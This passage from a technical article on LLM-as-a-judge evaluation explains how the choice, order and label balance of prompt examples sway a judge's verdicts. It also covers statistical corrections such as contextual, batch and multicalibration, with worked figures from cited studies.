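Changing the examples usually changes their order too, which mixes the second step with the third. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues avoided this by giving every set a default order (by label, then alphabetically) and applying the same shuffles to every set. This produces a grid with a row for each set and a column for each shuffle, so the spread along a row comes from order alone and the spread down a column comes from the choice of examples. Choosing new examples mattered 9% more than reordering them when models picked a label, and 46% more when they wrote out an answer. Judges mostly pick labels, so for them order may matter almost as much as the choice of examples.

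The redrawn sets should all have the same label balance and come from the same pool. Otherwise the third step also measures the effect of the fourth.

### How many draws are enough?

If acceptance rates vary between sets of examples with standard deviation $s$, the average over $n$ independent sets has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. Ahmad and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.8 points over five single-example prompts on NExT-QA. Averaging over five such prompts gives a standard error of 6.8/√5, or about 3 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 6.8², or about 46, independent prompts.

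Their own results show that testing fewer examples can mislead. One of the five examples raised the system's measured accuracy by 16.1 points over a prompt with no example, but the average gain across all five was 5.9 points, which with a standard error of 3 was not clearly different from zero. The system that wrote the answers also saw these examples, so the 6.8 points don't isolate the judge's sensitivity.

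An evaluator can often use far fewer draws by balancing the labels before averaging. With four examples per prompt and the Yes-skewed set left out, the standard deviation was only 2.0 points, so four draws bring the standard error down to 1 point. Including that set raises the standard deviation to 11.8 points, and reaching the same standard error would require about 140 draws.

Comparisons between two systems should use the same sets of examples for both, so that a set that makes the judge lenient raises both scores. If each system's score has the standard deviation of 6.8 points used earlier, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across sets, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 6.8 × √0.2, or 3.0 points. About nine draws are then enough for a standard error of 1 point. With separate draws for each system, the same precision would take more than 90 draws per system.

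### Changing the balance and switching the labels

The fourth step needs several random sets of examples at each label balance, because a single set can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the contents. Ahmad and colleagues' Yes-skewed set had this weakness. For prompts with four examples, eight sets at each of the five possible balances make 40 prompts, or 8,000 calls for 200 items. The evaluator can then check whether the log odds rise by the same amount for every item, as they should if the judge has learned only about the base rate.

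In the fifth step, the evaluator keeps the examples but reverses their labels, as Yao and colleagues did with past refund cases. The evaluator should also test a version with no labels. Any effect that remains without labels comes from the facts in the examples, and in the refund experiment that effect pushed verdicts the opposite way.

Switching labels is most useful on vague or borderline examples, because a sensible grader could have given them either label. Reversing the label on an obviously correct answer may suggest that the labels are mistakes, and a Bayesian judge would then be right to disregard them.

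### Comparing the verdicts with people's

The first five steps measure how far verdicts move, and only human labels can show whether they move in the right direction. With such labels, an evaluator can also correct a judge's acceptance rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

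$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts, $q_1$ is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts, $q_0$ is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, and $\hat\theta$ is the corrected acceptance rate. If a judge with $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.7 accepts 70% of answers, the corrected rate is 0.4/0.6, or 67%. With 200 human labels split evenly between acceptable and unacceptable answers, their method would give a 95% interval of roughly ±8 percentage points, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers.

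The formula is only valid for the prompt that produced $q_0$ and $q_1$. With one of Ahmad and colleagues' balanced sets, $q_1$ was 0.63 and $q_0$ was 0.54. The same judge accepted 86% with the Yes-skewed set, and applying the balanced set's figures to that rate gives an impossible 238%. Even for the right prompt, this judge is so weak that the formula divides by 0.17, so each percentage point of error in the acceptance rate becomes about six points of error in the result.

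Human labels contain mistakes too. If annotators are right 90% of the time, a perfect judge will appear wrong on one item in ten. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the annotators' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the judge's. The errors are probably not independent on vague answers, which are hard for both the annotators and the judge.

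### Fresh contexts and balanced examples

Grading each item in a new conversation keeps the judge's earlier verdicts out of the prompt, so they can't affect later ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through both direct calls and an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. In batches, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4% on coherence and from 100% to 91.0% on factual statements. The program also used unknown sampling settings, so batching may not explain the whole drop.

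*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) supports the same advice. It reports that with many items in one prompt, accuracy depended more on where items with particular labels appeared than on which items the researchers had sampled.

Grading each item in a separate call repeats the instructions and examples every time. If these take 800 tokens and each item takes 200, then 50 separate calls process 50,000 tokens, while one prompt with all 50 items has 10,800. Separate calls also prevent the judge from using legitimate information from the other items, such as how good this batch of submissions is. Evaluators usually want that separation, since an answer's grade shouldn't depend on the other answers, but it is the wrong choice when the task is to rank submissions against each other.

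Balancing the Yes and No labels takes no extra work if enough graded examples exist. Balancing kept the acceptance rate of Ahmad and colleagues' judge close to the human consensus. But the judge's agreement with people on individual items was low with every set of examples, ranging from 0.17 to 0.36 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement. The two human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.69.

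A balanced set of examples moves a judge's expected acceptance rate toward 50% if the judge treats the set as a random sample. Suppose people accept 95% of answers, and the judge starts with a prior of 95% that has the weight of ten examples. Two Yes and two No labels would lower its expected acceptance rate to (9.5 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 82%. When the true rate is far from 50%, it may be better to state the rate in the prompt, or to state that the labels don't reflect it, and then check that this changes the judge's outputs.

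### Averaging over orders and draws

Averaging the judge's probabilities over several orders removes the part of its log loss that comes from using one arbitrary order. This remedy assumes, as *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) states, that the examples form an unordered set, so a model should give the same probabilities whatever their order. With four examples, an evaluator can use four rotations of the list, so that each example comes last once. This takes four calls per item and addresses the most obvious recency effect, but it doesn't test all 24 orders.

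When the order carries meaning, for example because the first item defines a term that the rest use, averaging over orders mixes good prompts with confusing ones. Averaging also can't correct an error that the judge makes in every order.

Li and colleagues tried picking the best order of examples instead. In classification, testing 16 to 32 orders on labelled items recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled items were enough. But good orders rarely carry over to other datasets, so an evaluator would have to repeat the search for each task.

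The order of the responses can similarly affect judges that compare two responses. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) added the probabilities from both orders instead of declaring a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. For Llama-3.1-70B, this cut the rate of inconsistent rankings, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, from 15.2% to 4.4%. Much of the gain probably came from having fewer ties. Swapping the responses also does not change the effect of the prompt's examples.

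Averaging repeated calls with an unchanged prompt is cheaper, because the provider may charge for the input only once, but it removes only random noise. If the examples make a judge lenient, the average will be lenient too. Lail and Markham raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% by averaging eight scores for each response, at five times the cost. Part of that gain came from having fewer ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%, so an evaluator whose judge gives only pass or fail verdicts would probably gain less.

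### Correcting the probabilities

It takes less work to estimate how far the prompt pushes the judge towards Yes and correct for it. Zhao et al. (2021) did this for classifiers in *Calibrate Before Use*, with a method called contextual calibration. They put a meaningless input such as "N/A" after the examples, recorded the model's probabilities, and adjusted all later predictions by the amount needed to give each label the same probability on that input. If the judge gives "N/A" a 70% chance of Yes, the correction divides every item's odds of Yes by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. An item at 65% falls to 44%, and its verdict changes to No.

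Calibration greatly helped the models of the time. *Calibrate Before Use* tested GPT-3 on sorting news articles by topic with four examples. Calibration raised accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3.

The method suits judges less well. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" can carry meaning in tasks with two texts, since a model may conclude that "N/A" follows from "N/A" simply because the two match. Similarly, a judge that compares an answer with a reference would correctly say Yes when both are "N/A". The correction would treat that Yes as bias and make the judge too strict.

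Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs instead. If the judge's average probability of Yes over the batch is 70%, the method treats the 20 percentage points above 50% as bias. This works only if about half of the batch is acceptable. Suppose a judge gives one system's answers an average of 80% and another's 40%, and both averages are right. Calibrating each system separately would move both averages towards 50% and erase most of the difference the evaluator wanted to measure. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating one correction from both systems' pooled answers, and can use a small human-labelled sample to set a better target than 50%.

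Both corrections need access to the judge's probabilities, and both shift the log odds of every item by the same amount, so they can undo a change in the cut-off but can't improve the ranking of items. Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration to correct their judge's response to Yes-skewed examples, but did not test it.

Multicalibration can correct different kinds of item by different amounts. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in a group of answers, and people prefer 70% of them, but only 55% of the long ones and 85% of the short ones. The judge is calibrated overall and biased towards length. Multicalibration requires the average error to be close to zero within every group $g$ and every band $I$ of confidence:

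$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X)\;\big|\; g(X)=1,\; f(X)\in I\,\big] \approx 0$$

Here $f(X)$ is the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first of two responses, and $Y$ is 1 if they do.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) trains such a correction on human preferences, using the judge's stated confidence and a numerical representation of the two responses. The correction needs only one call to the judge per comparison and no token probabilities. Across five datasets, the median reduction was 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for a judge's preference for its own model family. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which would be unlikely if the correction shifted all items equally.

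The method requires human labels. The datasets held between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons, and the gains were largest on the large ones. It is also weak on rare groups and on biases that the numerical representation doesn't capture. The tests did not vary the examples in the prompt. An evaluator could supply the label balance of the examples as a known group, but would then need human labels for verdicts made under each balance.

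### Scored references and re-decided labels

Showing the judge one scored response as a reference is meant to fix the scale that the judge uses. In Lail and Markham's test, a poor response worked slightly better as the reference than a good one, with 73.8% accuracy against 72.4%, perhaps because it is easier to see that an answer beats a bad one. A reference adds almost nothing once the evaluator averages several scores. Combining references with every other technique they tried gave 82.6%, less than the 83.6% from averaging and a one-sentence criterion alone. A reference scored by a person rather than the model might give the judge useful information, but it might also pull the scores of similar answers towards its own.

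When examples come from a store of past decisions, some of the labels may be wrong. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, Yao and colleagues had a verifier model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and the prompt showed this decision instead of the stored one. They flipped a quarter of the stored labels at random and aimed to cut the resulting shift in verdicts by at least 70%. The four versions of the method they tried cut it by an estimated 31–50%, and none of the reductions was clearly different from zero.

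Their planned measure also counted shifts caused by the verifier's own errors. An additional analysis counted only movement in the direction of the flipped labels, and it was more favourable:

| Labels in the prompt | Shift, random flips | Shift, flips in the cases most likely to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | 18 points | 40 points |
| Decided again by a verifier | −2 to 6 points | 5 to 10 points |
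| None | 3 points | 17 points |

So with random errors, deleting the labels worked about as well as making extra calls to check them. Even when every stored label was right, the verifiers changed between 22% and 30% of the decisions made with the stored labels. Repeating the original prompt changed 15%, and the excess over that figure was clear for only one of the four versions.

Re-deciding has a deeper cost if people made the original decisions, because it replaces evidence of the organisation's standard with another model's output.

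### When a remedy removes useful learning

Each remedy discards some information in the prompt on the assumption that it is worthless. Averaging over orders discards the order of the examples. Contextual and batch calibration discard any general shift towards Yes or No, including one that the judge was right to make. For example, if three examples show vague answers failing, an ideal judge should become less willing to accept vague answers. In a batch of mostly vague answers, batch calibration would reverse the resulting shift towards No as if it were bias.

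Yao and colleagues' results on simpler cases suggest how much accuracy an evaluator could lose if the labels on past cases were hidden. They gave DeepSeek requests that one step of arithmetic could settle, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. Its accuracy was 79.9% with no past cases, 93.8% with correctly labelled ones and 81.2% with flipped labels. The gap between correct and flipped labels could still be due to chance. If it is real, hiding the labels would have protected DeepSeek from bad ones but removed most of the benefit of good ones.

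To check for this, an evaluator can have the judge grade a set of human-labelled items with no examples, with the examples, and with the examples plus the remedy. A large share of the items should be borderline, since examples change those verdicts most. If the examples raise agreement with the human labels and the remedy lowers it to the level without examples, the remedy has removed what the judge learned from them. The remedy has removed mostly noise if agreement does not fall and shuffling or rebalancing the examples changes fewer verdicts.
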